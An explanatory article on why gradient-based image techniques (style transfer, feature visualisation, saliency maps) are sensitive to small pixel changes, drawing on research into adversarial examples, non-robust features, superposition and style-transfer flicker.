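# Why style transfer, feature visualisation and saliency maps are sensitive to small changes in the image

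## How do style transfer, feature visualisation and saliency maps work?

Style transfer, feature visualisation and saliency maps all produce a picture using an image classifier, a neural network that gives an image one score per class, such as "dog" or "bicycle". Style transfer makes art by combining the content of one picture, usually a photograph, with the texture and colour of another, usually a painting. Feature visualisation produces an image that strongly activates a chosen part of the network, which gives researchers a clue to what that part responds to. A saliency map helps explain the classifier's decision about an image by marking how much each pixel matters to it. All three techniques depend on calculating how fast the network's internal values or output scores change as each pixel changes.

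In one founding paper, *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) computed saliency maps for a deep network and generated images of whole classes, an idea they took from work that Erhan and colleagues had published in 2009. In another, *A Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style*, Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015) introduced style transfer with neural networks. Saliency maps are still among the most widely used tools for interpreting image classifiers, according to Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*. Style transfer has changed more. In *Style Transfer*, Zhang and Tang (2025) trace its move from slow optimisation of each picture to networks that restyle an image in milliseconds, and then to diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in stages. Some newer systems still use parts of the early method. *3D Multi-View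 Stylization with Pose-Free Correspondences Matching for Robust 3D Geometry Preservation* (2026), for example, measures content and style with a frozen copy of VGG-19, the classifier that Gatys and colleagues used.

### The classifier and its gradient

An image classifier is a function from pixel values to scores. A colour image of 200 by 200 pixels is a list of 120,000 numbers, three per pixel, and a classifier for 1,000 classes turns that list into 1,000 scores. It predicts the class with the highest score. A final step, the softmax, can convert the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

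A convolutional network, the type behind most of the work described here, computes its scores from the pixels through a series of layers. Each convolutional layer is a collection of image filters. A filter passes over the layer's input and computes one number, called an activation, at each position. The grid of activations from one filter is a channel (or feature map), and the next layer takes all these channels as its input. Simonyan and colleagues trained a network on 1.2 million photographs. It had 64 filters in its first convolutional layer and 256 in each of the next four, followed by fully connected layers, in which every unit takes input from every unit of the layer before. The last layer produced the 1,000 class scores.

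Early and late layers hold different information. Gatys and colleagues reconstructed a photograph from the activations of one layer at a time. They recovered it almost perfectly from the early layers, but the later layers gave them only the objects and their arrangement, without the exact pixel values.

Most of these networks also contain ReLUs (rectified linear units). A ReLU leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero (its output is max(0, *x*)). This makes the network piecewise linear. As long as no unit's input crosses zero, each score changes in proportion to a small change in the image. When an input crosses zero, the proportions change abruptly. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) point out that the near-linearity is intentional, because it makes networks easier to train.

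The input gradient of a score lists how fast the score changes as each pixel value changes. For the 200-by-200 image it has 120,000 entries. Backpropagation, an algorithm that works from the output back towards the pixels, computes all of them in a single pass. At each ReLU it leaves the gradient unchanged if the unit's input was positive and sets it to zero otherwise. Engineers also use backpropagation to adjust a network's weights during training, but here the weights stay fixed and the derivatives are with respect to the image.

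Training directly constrains a classifier's scores but puts very little direct constraint on its input gradient. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) cites a 2021 result by Srinivas and Fleuret, who showed that one can alter the gradients of a standard classifier arbitrarily without affecting its accuracy. So two classifiers could agree on every test photograph and still produce quite different pictures when someone displays their gradients as a saliency map or uses them to modify an image.

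### Changing an image in many small steps

Feature visualisation and the original form of style transfer are both cases of iterative image optimisation. The method starts from some image *x*(0), often random noise, and needs a function *J* that is high when an image has the desired property. It then repeats one update:

$$x(t+1) = x(t) + \eta \, \nabla J(x(t))$$

Here *x*(*t*) is the image after *t* steps, ∇*J*(*x*(*t*)) is the gradient of *J* with respect to the pixels, and η is a small positive number that scales the step. Each step changes all the pixels in the direction that raises *J* fastest. People often choose a faster variant that also uses past gradients. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) ran one such variant, Adam, for 2,560 steps per image in *Feature Visualization*.

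For feature visualisation, *J* is simply the activity of whatever the researcher wants to visualise. Olah and colleagues list the options: one neuron at one position, a whole channel, an entire layer, or the score of a class. Simonyan and colleagues chose a class score and subtracted a penalty for extreme pixel values:

$$J(x) = S_c(x) - \lambda \lVert x \rVert_2^2$$

where *S*<sub>c</sub> is the score for class *c* and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Both groups got better images from the raw score than from the softmax probability. The usual explanation is that the easiest way to raise the probability of one class is often to push down the scores of the others, which does nothing to make the image look more like the class in question. Olah and colleagues also allow that the softmax may just be harder to optimise through.

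For style transfer, *J* measures how well the new image matches two sources at once. It is the negative of two mismatches:

$$J(x) = -\alpha \, L_{\text{content}}(x) - \beta \, L_{\text{style}}(x)$$

The content mismatch compares the new image with the photograph. It adds up the squared differences between their activations in one fairly late layer, where objects and layout matter more than exact pixels. The style mismatch compares the new image with the painting, and it needs a description of texture that ignores where things are. For every pair of channels *i* and *j* in a layer, Gatys and colleagues multiply the two activations at each position *k* and sum over all positions:

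$$G_{ij} = \sum_k F_{ik} F_{jk}$$

The resulting table is the Gram matrix. Suppose one channel responds to yellow and another to curved strokes. The entry for this pair is large if the painting has yellow curved strokes somewhere, but the sum discards where they are. The brushwork of a painting can therefore spread over the houses in a photograph while the houses stay in place. Gatys and colleagues did this with a view of the riverfront in Tübingen and van Gogh's *The Starry Night*, starting from white noise and setting α to a thousandth of β.

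This procedure is slow because every picture needs its own search. *Neural Style Transfer* (Jing, Yang and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes it from methods that train a second network in advance, which then restyles any photograph in one pass, without a search. The early networks of this kind still learned by minimising the same two mismatches, computed with the same kind of classifier.

### Why a saliency map is a first step

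Computing a plain gradient saliency map requires no iteration. Simonyan and colleagues begin with a linear score, *w*·*x* + *b*, where the size of each weight in *w* shows how much its pixel matters. A deep network's score is far from linear across all images, but a linear function approximates it near a particular photograph *x*(0). The weights of that function are the gradient of the score with respect to the pixels, evaluated at *x*(0). The map shows the absolute value of each entry in this gradient. For a colour image, it shows the largest of the three absolute values at each pixel.

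If the same photograph is put into the update rule with *J* equal to the class score, the first step is *x*(1) = *x*(0) + η∇*S*<sub>c</sub>(*x*(0)). The saliency map is computed from the same gradient, so it shows, up to sign, the direction of an iterative method's first step from this photograph. The two methods therefore share a weakness. If the gradient has large entries along a pattern that no person would notice, a saliency map marks the pattern as important, and an iterative method starts adding it to the image, recomputes the gradient and probably adds more.

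Some explanations use more than one gradient. Integrated gradients, a common refinement, averages the gradients at a series of images between a blank baseline and the photograph. The series is fixed beforehand, so the method does not search. Other explanations do use an iterative search, such as the optimised masks in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (2017).

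### Adversarial examples and small changes

An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered slightly, often invisibly, so that a classifier gets it wrong. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) uses the standard example of a panda picture. The network labels the original correctly but gives a different answer for a copy that looks identical to a person.

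In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named these images "adversarial examples". They took a photograph *x* and a wrong label *l*, and searched for the smallest change *r* that made the classifier assign *l* to *x* + *r*, while keeping all pixel values between 0 and 1. On every network they studied, they found a hard-to-see change that worked for each sample they tried. The classifier AlexNet labelled every altered photograph in one set "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 examples was about 0.0065, which is less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

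A year later Goodfellow and colleagues showed that a single step can be enough to cause a misclassification. They computed the gradient of the classifier's error with respect to the pixels, then moved every pixel by the same tiny amount ε, up or down according to the sign of its entry in the gradient. A saliency map also uses a gradient with respect to the pixels, but it takes the gradient of a class score instead of the error, and it keeps only the size of each entry, where the attack keeps only the sign. Repeating the attack many times gives the update rule again, with *J* set to the classifier's error.

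Researchers mostly use two measures of the size of a change to an image. L<sub>∞</sub> is the largest change to any pixel value. L<sub>2</sub>, the Euclidean distance, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Two changes can be the same size by one measure and very different by the other. If each of the 10,000 pixels in a 100 by 100 grey image shifts by one brightness step, or 1/255, the largest change is 1/255 and the Euclidean distance is 100/255. If just one pixel changes by 100 steps instead, the Euclidean distance is the same, but the largest change is a hundred times greater and the pixel is easily visible as a dot.

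Goodfellow and colleagues preferred to measure the largest change because an 8-bit image discards everything finer than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a sensible classifier should not respond to smaller differences. But neither measure tracks human vision closely, and *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) acknowledges that no distance metric is a perfect measure of perceptual similarity. In a paper, "imperceptible" often means that the change stayed under a limit the researchers chose.

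### Two kinds of sensitivity

Discussions of robustness often conflate two problems, instability and exploitation. Instability means that two nearly identical inputs give different results. Exploitation means that the search itself uses pixel changes people cannot see, and the finished picture consists largely of them.

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, describe a hypothetical doctor who might use a saliency map to choose where to take a biopsy. A classifier labels two indistinguishable pathology images malignant, but their maps highlight different regions. Ghorbani and colleagues built such pairs from ordinary photographs by searching for the small change that most disrupted the map. Random noise can also disrupt a map. When *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) tested maps for a detector of AI-made images on 184 pictures, slight noise in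 the input reordered the importance of the pixels almost arbitrarily. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) links such changes to ReLUs, whose gradients can differ sharply between two images that look the same and receive the same label. In style transfer, the instability appears as flicker, which Gupta, Johnson and colleagues (2017), in *Characterizing and Improving Stability in Neural Style Transfer*, saw in fast style-transfer networks even when the camera and the scene were both still.

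A search for the image that a classifier scores highest as a motorcycle can exploit the classifier and return what looks like television static. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) produced images that were unrecognisable to people but that a network labelled with over 99% confidence. When they searched for static-like images by mutating pixels at random and keeping the best results, only 45 of 1,000 classes reached that confidence. A search that follows the gradient has much better guidance, and although each step may be too small to see, hundreds of steps in a consistent direction produce a visible change. Olah and colleagues report that plain gradient ascent on a neuron ends in noise and "nonsensical high-frequency patterns", which they link to adversarial examples, and *Probing the Probes* (2025) describes the same outcome for unrestricted searches.

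A linear classifier can have one of the two problems without the other. Its input gradient is the same for every image, so its gradient saliency map never changes. Yet Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%, then raised the error to 99% by shifting each pixel by a quarter of the brightness range, in a direction set by the sign of its weight. The shift is visible, but the digits stay legible, and the pattern has no recognisable connection with 3s or 7s. A search that followed this gradient would move the image directly towards that pattern.

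A plain saliency map can be unstable when the image changes slightly, but it involves no search that could exploit the network's sensitivity to small changes. Feature visualisation that starts from noise has no input photograph to disturb, so the main concern is that its search will exploit this sensitivity. Optimisation-based style transfer uses both a photograph and a search, so it can have both problems.

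In *Adversarially Robust Neural Style Transfer*, Nakano (2019) found that style transfer gave better pictures with a robust classifier, one trained so that small worst-case pixel changes alter its output little. Engstrom and colleagues had found that feature visualisation works on robust classifiers without the usual restrictions on the image. Nakano therefore noted that style transfer was not the only technique of its type that "magically works better with adversarial robustness".

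More recent work has extended the pattern beyond ordinary classifiers. In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) studied CLIP, a network that places images and captions in a common space. They started from a plain grey image and adjusted it so that CLIP would place it close to a given photograph. The ordinary version of CLIP gave adversarial noise, while a robust version gave a picture with the right content. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* also uses a robust classifier to guide image generation. The benefit is less clear for saliency maps. Bhusal and colleagues found that robust training made the maps sparser and steadier under input noise, but could also make them shift more when the classifier's scores had barely changed.

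## How do invisible pixel changes steer the search?

Changing one pixel by one brightness step barely affects a classifier's score, but the score depends on every pixel at once. The gradient gives the direction in which these tiny effects add up, and an iterative search moves in that direction hundreds of times.

### How tiny changes add up

Consider a linear score, *w*·*x* + *b*, for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size. The image is a list of 150,528 numbers between 0 and 1. Suppose every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and move each number by 1/255, up if its weight is positive and down if it is negative. Each move raises the score by only about 0.00004, but the total rise is

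$$150{,}528 \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{1}{255} \approx 5.9$$

If the other class scores stay the same, this rise multiplies the class's softmax odds by about 365, even though no pixel value has changed by more than the smallest step an ordinary image file can store.

Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If a coin toss decides whether each value goes up or down, the average effect on the score is zero and the typical effect is √150,528 × 0.01/255, or about 0.015. The aligned change moves the score 388 times as far. This ratio is the square root of the number of values, so doubling the image's width and height doubles the ratio.

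Goodfellow and colleagues gave the general rule that the score can rise by ε*mn*, where *n* is the number of inputs, *m* is the average size of the weights and ε is the largest change to any input. They compared the effect to accidental steganography (hiding a message inside a picture), because a faint signal that matches the weights can outweigh a much stronger one that does not. In the example above, repainting a patch of 50 by 50 pixels with an unrelated pattern might shift each of its 7,500 numbers up or down at random by half the brightness range. Anyone would notice the patch, but the score would typically change by only about 0.43.

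Cancellation also explains why training on noisy images gives so little protection against adversarial examples. One of Goodfellow and colleagues' handwritten-digit networks misclassified 89.4% of single-step adversarial examples. Training with random noise of the same maximum size gave error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% for two kinds of noise, while training on adversarial examples reduced the error rate to 17.9%.

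Because a deep network is not linear, its score may not keep rising at the rate its gradient predicts. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this for ReLU networks, which are linear within separate regions of image space. An image and its single-step adversarial copy lay in different regions, and the path between them crossed more regions than a path in a random direction. That rules out the strict version of the linear account, in which both images share a region. It is weaker evidence against the looser version, in which the network is only approximately linear between them, because the number of borders crossed does not show how much the slope changes at each one. The success of the single-step attack is hard to explain unless the gradient is a fair guide over that distance.

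In a search, the accumulated change matters more than any single step. If gradient ascent on the linear score moves every number in the image by 1/255 per step, then after 20 steps the score has risen by 118, and the image has gained a faint pattern of static at 8% of the brightness range. High-frequency noise builds up this way in feature visualisations when the search is unrestricted.

### How iteration amplifies a small difference

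The sum explains exploitation. Instability needs a separate calculation, because it concerns two searches that start from nearly the same image. Let one start at *x*(0) and the other at *x*(0) + δ(0). Subtracting one update rule from the other gives the difference after each step:

$$\delta(t+1) = \delta(t) + \eta \, \big[ \nabla J(x(t)+\delta(t)) - \nabla J(x(t)) \big]$$

If *J* is smooth and the difference is small, the bracket is approximately *H*δ(*t*), where *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of *J* at *x*(*t*). So

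$$\delta(t+1) \approx (I + \eta H)\,\delta(t)$$

where *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves δ unchanged. The curvature of *J* therefore decides what happens to the difference. In a direction where *J* has curvature λ (an eigenvalue of *H*), each step multiplies the difference by 1 + ηλ. If ηλ is 0.01, the difference grows by 1% a step, and over 512 steps it grows by a factor of 1.01<sup>512</sup>, or about 163. One brightness step becomes 163 of the 255 available. If ηλ is −0.01, the same number of steps shrinks the difference to about 0.6% of its original size.

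The reason is that gradient ascent works like walking uphill. Two walkers who start on either side of a valley floor climb opposite slopes and end up far apart, while two who start near the same summit converge as they approach the top, unless their strides are so long that they overshoot it. A search may pass through both kinds of terrain, and *H* changes along the way, so the factor of 163 applies only if differences along the same direction keep growing. The formula also assumes plain gradient ascent, whereas Adam rescales the step for each pixel, which changes the growth rates. *H* also limits how much a gradient saliency map can change between two nearby images.

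In a ReLU network, the class score has no curvature inside a linear region, so *H* is zero there. *H* is undefined at the kinks, where a unit switches on or off. If two images stay in the same region, the difference between them stays the same. If a kink separates them, their gradients differ by a fixed amount, however close together the images are. For example, suppose *J*(*x*) = max(0, *w*·*x*), and one image is just on the positive side of the kink while the other is just on the negative side. The first moves by η*w* at every step and the second never moves, so after 512 steps they are about 512η*w* apart. This growth is steady rather than exponential, but it does not depend on how small the original difference was.

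In a large network, two images that look identical can have many kinks between them, and the gradient jumps at each one. The average curvature between the two images is then the useful measure, because it includes all the jumps. The 1%-a-step calculation is a reasonable guide when the jumps are small and numerous, but a poor one when a single large jump dominates.

Style transfer has curvature even between kinks, because it squares activations to form the Gram matrix and then squares the difference from the painting's Gram matrix. Suppose a channel is active at two positions, and the image contains less of its texture than the painting does. The gradient of *J* with respect to each activation is then proportional to that activation. If the search could adjust the two activations directly, it would multiply both by the same factor, and the gap between them would widen. A slightly larger initial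 activation at one position can therefore help decide where a brushstroke appears.

A search can exploit a linear score even though *H* is zero everywhere and two searches never drift apart. A feature visualisation that comes out the same every time may therefore still result from exploiting the score.

### Checkerboards from strides and pooling

Some of the invisible pattern in a gradient comes from how the network shrinks an image as it passes through the layers. A strided convolution moves its filter more than one pixel at a time, usually two. On the backward pass, each filter position sends gradient back to the pixels it covered, and each pixel adds up what it receives. With a filter three pixels wide and a stride of two, pixels along a row alternate between being covered by one filter position and by two. In two dimensions, some pixels therefore receive gradient from four positions and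 others from one. *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* (Odena, Dumoulin and Olah, 2016) traced checkerboard patterns in generated images to this uneven overlap, and pointed out that the backward pass of a convolution has the same structure.

The gradient can be uneven even when a filter covers every pixel equally often. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with a 16-by-16 image and a 2-by-2 filter that moves two pixels at a time (a stride of two), so it covers every pixel exactly once. Three of the filter's weights are 1 and the fourth is −1, so the gradient of the summed output is −1 at one pixel in every block of four and 1 at the rest, which makes a regular grid. The effect is more extreme for a 1-by-1 filter with a stride of two, which skips three quarters of its inputs, so those inputs receive no gradient through that layer. *Model Stitching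 and Visualization How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time* (2023) notes that the popular classifiers ResNet34 and ResNet50 both contain such filters, and that the filters add noise when someone reconstructs an image by gradient descent.

Max pooling, another way to shrink an image, keeps only the largest activation in each small block. The backward pass sends the whole gradient to the position of that activation, whereas average pooling divides the gradient equally across the block. In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) measured how much fine detail the gradient contained at each layer of a ResNet50 and found a jump at every max-pooling step. An untrained network showed a similar trend, so part of the pattern doesn't depend on what the network has learned. Replacing max pooling with average pooling reduced the fine detail.

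These patterns can end up in finished pictures. Odena and colleagues trained a generator, a network that learns to produce images by following the gradient of a second network that scores them. When the scoring network began with a strided convolution, the generated images had a strong pattern that repeated every two pixels. With an ordinary convolution instead, the pattern was very mild. The scoring network's weights may also carry traces of the grid, because training uses the same backward pass. *Fixed smooth convolutional layer for avoiding checkerboard artifacts in CNNs* (2020) argues that this happens in image classifiers.

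Odena and colleagues suggested that uneven gradients might make adversarial examples worse, but they did not test this. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) attacked two ResNet50 classifiers with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value. The ordinary classifier labelled 0.7% of the altered images correctly, and the robustly trained one 61.6%. Robust training leaves strides and pooling in place, so they cannot fully explain a network's sensitivity, and what the network learns must contribute a great deal.

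### Are the patterns useful features or bugs?

A classifier may respond to an invisible pattern because the pattern really does help predict the class. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) made the case that many adversarial examples arise this way. They define a feature as any function *f* that turns an image into a number. For two classes, labelled *y* = 1 and *y* = −1, a useful non-robust feature agrees with the label on average, but a small worst-case change δ to each image can reverse the agreement:

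$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y f(x)\,] > 0 \quad \text{but} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \varepsilon} y f(x+\delta)\Big] < 0$$

Here 𝔼 is the average over the data. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it doesn't favour a visible feature, such as an ear, over an invisible pattern that is equally predictive.

Their main experiment tested whether a network could learn anything from invisible patterns alone. They used CIFAR-10, which contains 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes. For each training photograph, they picked a new class at random, altered the photograph slightly until an ordinary classifier assigned it to that class, and changed the label to match. A photograph labelled "cat" might therefore still look exactly like a dog. The changes had a Euclidean size of at most 0.5, an average of about two brightness steps per value. They then trained a new network on these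 apparently mislabelled photographs and tested it on unaltered ones with the correct labels.

The new network got 63.3% of them right, compared with 95.3% for a normally trained network and the 10% that guessing would get. On a nine-class version of ImageNet, a larger photograph collection, it got 87.9% right, compared with 96.6% for a normally trained network.

An attack towards "cat" could also slightly strengthen visible cat features, and the network might learn from those. Ilyas and colleagues therefore ran a stricter version of the experiment in which they gave all the altered images of a class, such as dogs, the same wrong label. Visible features now pointed consistently to the wrong answer. Accuracy fell to 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the reduced ImageNet, still far above chance.

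The idea also explains why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another, which is called transfer, because networks trained on similar data can learn the same fragile patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five types of network on the relabelled images, and the types that learned most from them were the easiest to fool with attacks made for the original classifier.

In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) replied that this depends on how one finds the adversarial examples. He attacked one classifier while keeping ten others, trained from different random starting weights, on the correct answer. Each step lowered the target classifier's error for the wrong label and the other networks' average error for the right one. With changes of up to 8/255, his attack fooled the target 98.6% of the time, nearly as often as the standard attack (99.6%). But it made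 a newly trained network choose the same wrong class only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for the standard attack.

When he repeated the stricter relabelling experiment with these examples, the new network classified only 2.5% of the ordinary test photographs correctly, compared with 23.7% when the examples came from the standard attack. His changes had fooled one network without adding anything that helped another recognise the class.

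Nakkiran also built a task with no fragile patterns in the data. Each image was all black or all white, with a little pixel noise, and a tenth of the labels were wrong. A simple linear classifier could solve the task and withstand very large changes to the images. But a deep network did not withstand them when it was trained until it had memorised nearly all the labels, including the wrong ones. Tiny changes then altered its answer on almost every test image. Stopping the training early gave a robust network, so the fragility in this task came from overfitting.

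In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accepted that bugs exist but argued that fixing them would not be enough, because standard attacks also change patterns that help classify ordinary images. They took Nakkiran's result as support for their account of transfer, since new networks learned nothing from the examples that did not transfer. They added that networks in their stricter experiment learned the invisible patterns better than the visible objects. Nakkiran's replication supports this only in part. When he limited the Euclidean size of the standard attack, accuracy was 33.2% on the correct labels and 27.3% on the wrong labels that matched the visible objects. When he limited the largest change instead, the figures were 23.7% and 40.4%, so the network learned the visible objects better.

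The definition of non-robust features is more open to dispute than the experiment. Nakkiran objects that it is so loose that every dataset contains them. For example, adding a fragile feature with no predictive value to a robust, useful one would produce a mixture that counts as a non-robust feature. Engstrom and colleagues concede that their theory allows such mixtures, but answer that if these were the only non-robust features, a network trained on the relabelled images could not have classified ordinary ones correctly. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) also questions whether the patterns are useful in general, since Ilyas and colleagues had extracted them from networks trained on labelled images.

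Some of the patterns may be fragments of things people can see, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) trained a network on randomly relabelled images, then tested it on pictures rebuilt to contain only the features a robust classifier uses. The network should have scored at chance if the invisible patterns were unrelated to visible objects. It scored between 21% and 23% on CIFAR-10, where chance is 10%, and between 24% and 31% on the nine ImageNet classes, where chance is about 11%. Under the stricter relabelling, the CIFAR-10 score fell to between 11% and 14%, while the ImageNet score stayed above 21%. The ImageNet result is the better evidence that the invisible patterns overlap with visible features.

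### What newer tests have found

*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) repeated the random relabelling on five sets of small medical images. The new networks beat chance on all five. They reached 59.24% accuracy on one set of tissue images, where guessing would give 11%, and 81.62% on chest X-rays for pneumonia, where guessing would give 50%. These figures average the accuracy for each class, so a common diagnosis cannot inflate them.

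A robust classifier, which had learned to ignore the fragile patterns, scored 76.08% on the tissue images, while an ordinary one scored 88.55%. But when the researchers degraded the test images with noise, blur, compression and similar changes, the robust classifier scored 45.78% and the ordinary one 24.89%. So the patterns helped only while the images closely resembled the training data, and accidental damage, like a deliberate attack, could make them useless. These tests used images of only 32 by 32 pixels, and larger scans may behave differently.

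Crawford and colleagues tried to measure how often an attack uses predictive patterns in the data rather than a bug in one network. They trained four more copies of the attacked classifier from different random starting weights. They then measured how much each altered image changed the copies' average output, compared with the typical difference between real images of the two classes. They attributed the attack to a pattern in the data if the average output changed, and to a bug in the original network if it barely changed.

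On CIFAR-10, 64.3% of successful attacks with a limit of 1/255 moved the copies' output by less than a tenth of the normal difference between classes. The share fell as the limit rose, to 39.6% at 3/255, 14.5% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. A feature visualisation usually changes the image by much more than 8/255, so its noise probably comes more from shared predictive patterns than from the quirks of one network. This is an extrapolation, because these attacks started from photographs and targeted class scores, whereas a visualisation often starts from noise and targets a hidden unit.

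The bugs also sat where the classifier's error curved sharply around the altered image, and small flips, crops, rotations and colour changes usually undid them. Crawford and colleagues built one set of attacks to avoid fooling the copies. After these transformations, only 3.9% of the images from that set kept their wrong label, compared with 95.1% for ordinary attacks. Sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that favours solutions where small changes to the weights matter little, cut the share of bugs at 1/255 from 64.3% to 27.8%, but it did not increase the size of the change an attacker needed to alter the predictive patterns. Reducing curvature can therefore remove many bugs while leaving the fragile features in place.

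### Does superposition cause the sensitivity?

A network may also be fragile because of the way it stores what it has learned. Superposition means that a network represents more features than it has units, so that many features share the same units. Each feature is then a direction in the space of activations, and the directions cannot all be at right angles. If feature *i* has strength *a*<sub>i</sub> and direction *v*<sub>i</sub>, the network's reading of feature *j* is

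$$a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i \,(v_i \cdot v_j)$$

where every *v* has length one. The sum is interference from the other features. On ordinary images it is small, because few features are active at once. An attacker can activate many of them slightly. If 100 features each overlap with the target by 0.05, raising each by 0.2 adds 1.0 to the reading, as much as activating the target itself at full strength. This is the pixel sum again, with features in place of pixels.

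Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea in toy networks that had to store up to 100 features in 20 units. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack, and training them to resist attacks reduced the superposition. In a real classifier, ResNet18, they could only test whether this training reduces superposition, because nobody has a way to adjust superposition directly in such a network. They used sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to break activations down into separate features. The autoencoders reconstructed the activations of attack-resistant classifiers more accurately than those of ordinary ones, which Gorton and Lewis read as a sign of less superposition. This evidence is indirect and cannot show how much of an ordinary classifier's sensitivity is caused by superposition.

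Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, made more precise predictions by calculating the best attack on toy networks from the angles between their features. Attacks found by following the gradient closely matched the calculated ones (a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match). When they gave the network as many dimensions as classes, the features no longer had to overlap, and all 1,000 attacks failed.

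They then trained vision transformers, a newer type of image classifier, with a narrow layer just before the class scores. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the overlap between classes predicted an attack's side effects on the other class scores with a correlation of 0.89 when the layer had two units, but only 0.16 when it had ten. The two-unit network was also much less accurate, at 58.7% compared with 89.3%, so few people would want to use it. In networks without a narrow layer, strengthening weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, also raised the correlation, from 0.14 to 0.79.

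Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary to make a network vulnerable. Their account can also be compatible with the non-robust features explanation, because a pattern that is useful in the data can be fragile due to how the network stores it. The same feature could be easy to exploit if its direction overlaps with the directions that decide the class, and robust if it does not.

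## Why does style transfer flicker, and why does it fail with some classifiers?

Style transfer can make the brushwork in a video jump from frame to frame even when nothing in the scene moves. On single photographs, it works well with VGG, a family of classifiers from 2014, but often badly with newer and more accurate ones such as ResNet-50. The arithmetic of the style loss explains the flicker fairly well. There are two rival explanations for the failures with newer classifiers, and neither fits all the evidence.

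### Many patterns match one style

Style transfer searches for an image *p* that has a low content loss and a low style loss, the two mismatches that Gatys and colleagues defined. Gupta and colleagues write them as

$$L_{\text{content}}(p) = \sum_j \frac{1}{C_j H_j W_j} \lVert \Phi_j(p) - \Phi_j(c) \rVert^2$$

$$L_{\text{style}}(p) = \sum_j \frac{1}{C_j H_j W_j} \lVert G_j(p) - G_j(s) \rVert^2$$

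Here *c* is the photograph, *s* is the painting, and Φ<sub>j</sub>(*x*) is a table of the activations that an image *x* produces in layer *j* of the classifier. The table has one row for each of the layer's *C* channels and one column for each of its *H* × *W* positions. The Gram matrix *G* = ΦΦ<sup>T</sup> contains only sums over positions, so many different tables have the same Gram matrix and therefore the same style loss.

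If a layer has one channel and two positions, and the painting's activations there are 3 and 4, its Gram matrix is a single number, 3² + 4² = 25. The new image matches the style perfectly if the squares of its own two activations also add up to 25, so the solutions form a circle of radius 5. Activations that have passed through a ReLU cannot be negative, which leaves a quarter of the circle, from (5, 0) to (0, 5). The ends of this arc are 7.07 apart, and moving from the first to the second shifts all of the texture from the left position to the right.

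The style loss is zero everywhere on the arc, so the choice between solutions depends on the photograph. Suppose the content loss uses the same layer, and the photograph shows a blank wall with activations of only 0.02 and 0.01. The closest point on the arc is (4.47, 2.24). If sensor noise in the next frame changes the activations to 0.01 and 0.02, the closest point becomes (2.24, 4.47). A difference of 0.014 between the frames' activations produces a difference of 3.16 between those of the stylised pictures, about 224 times as large. This factor is the radius of the circle divided by the length of the photograph's activation vector, so the flicker should be worst where the style's activations are large and the photograph's are small. Real systems usually take content and style from different layers and balance the two losses, so the number is only an illustration.

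Gupta and colleagues extended the circle to any number of channels. According to their theorem, a table of activations matches the style exactly if it lies on a sphere whose radius is the square root of the Gram matrix's trace. (The trace is the sum of the diagonal entries, which here equals the sum of all the squared activations.) Half of this is right, because every solution does lie on the sphere. But with more than one channel, most points on the sphere are not solutions. Compare these two tables, each with two channels and two positions:

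$$\Phi_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \Phi_2 = \begin{pmatrix} \sqrt{2} & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The Gram matrices of Φ<sub>1</sub> and Φ<sub>2</sub> both have a trace of 2, so Φ<sub>1</sub> and Φ<sub>2</sub> lie on the same sphere. But the first matrix has 1 and 1 on its diagonal, while the second has 2 and 0. The proof assumes that any point on the sphere can be rotated to any other without changing the Gram matrix, which is true only when the table has a single row.

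The solutions are the matrices Φ*U*, where Φ holds the painting's activations and *U* is an orthogonal matrix (a rotation or reflection) that mixes the positions in the same way for every channel. The trace only limits how far apart these solutions can be. If neither of two solutions has negative entries, the squared distance between them is at most twice the trace, which again gives a maximum distance of 7.07 for the one-channel example.

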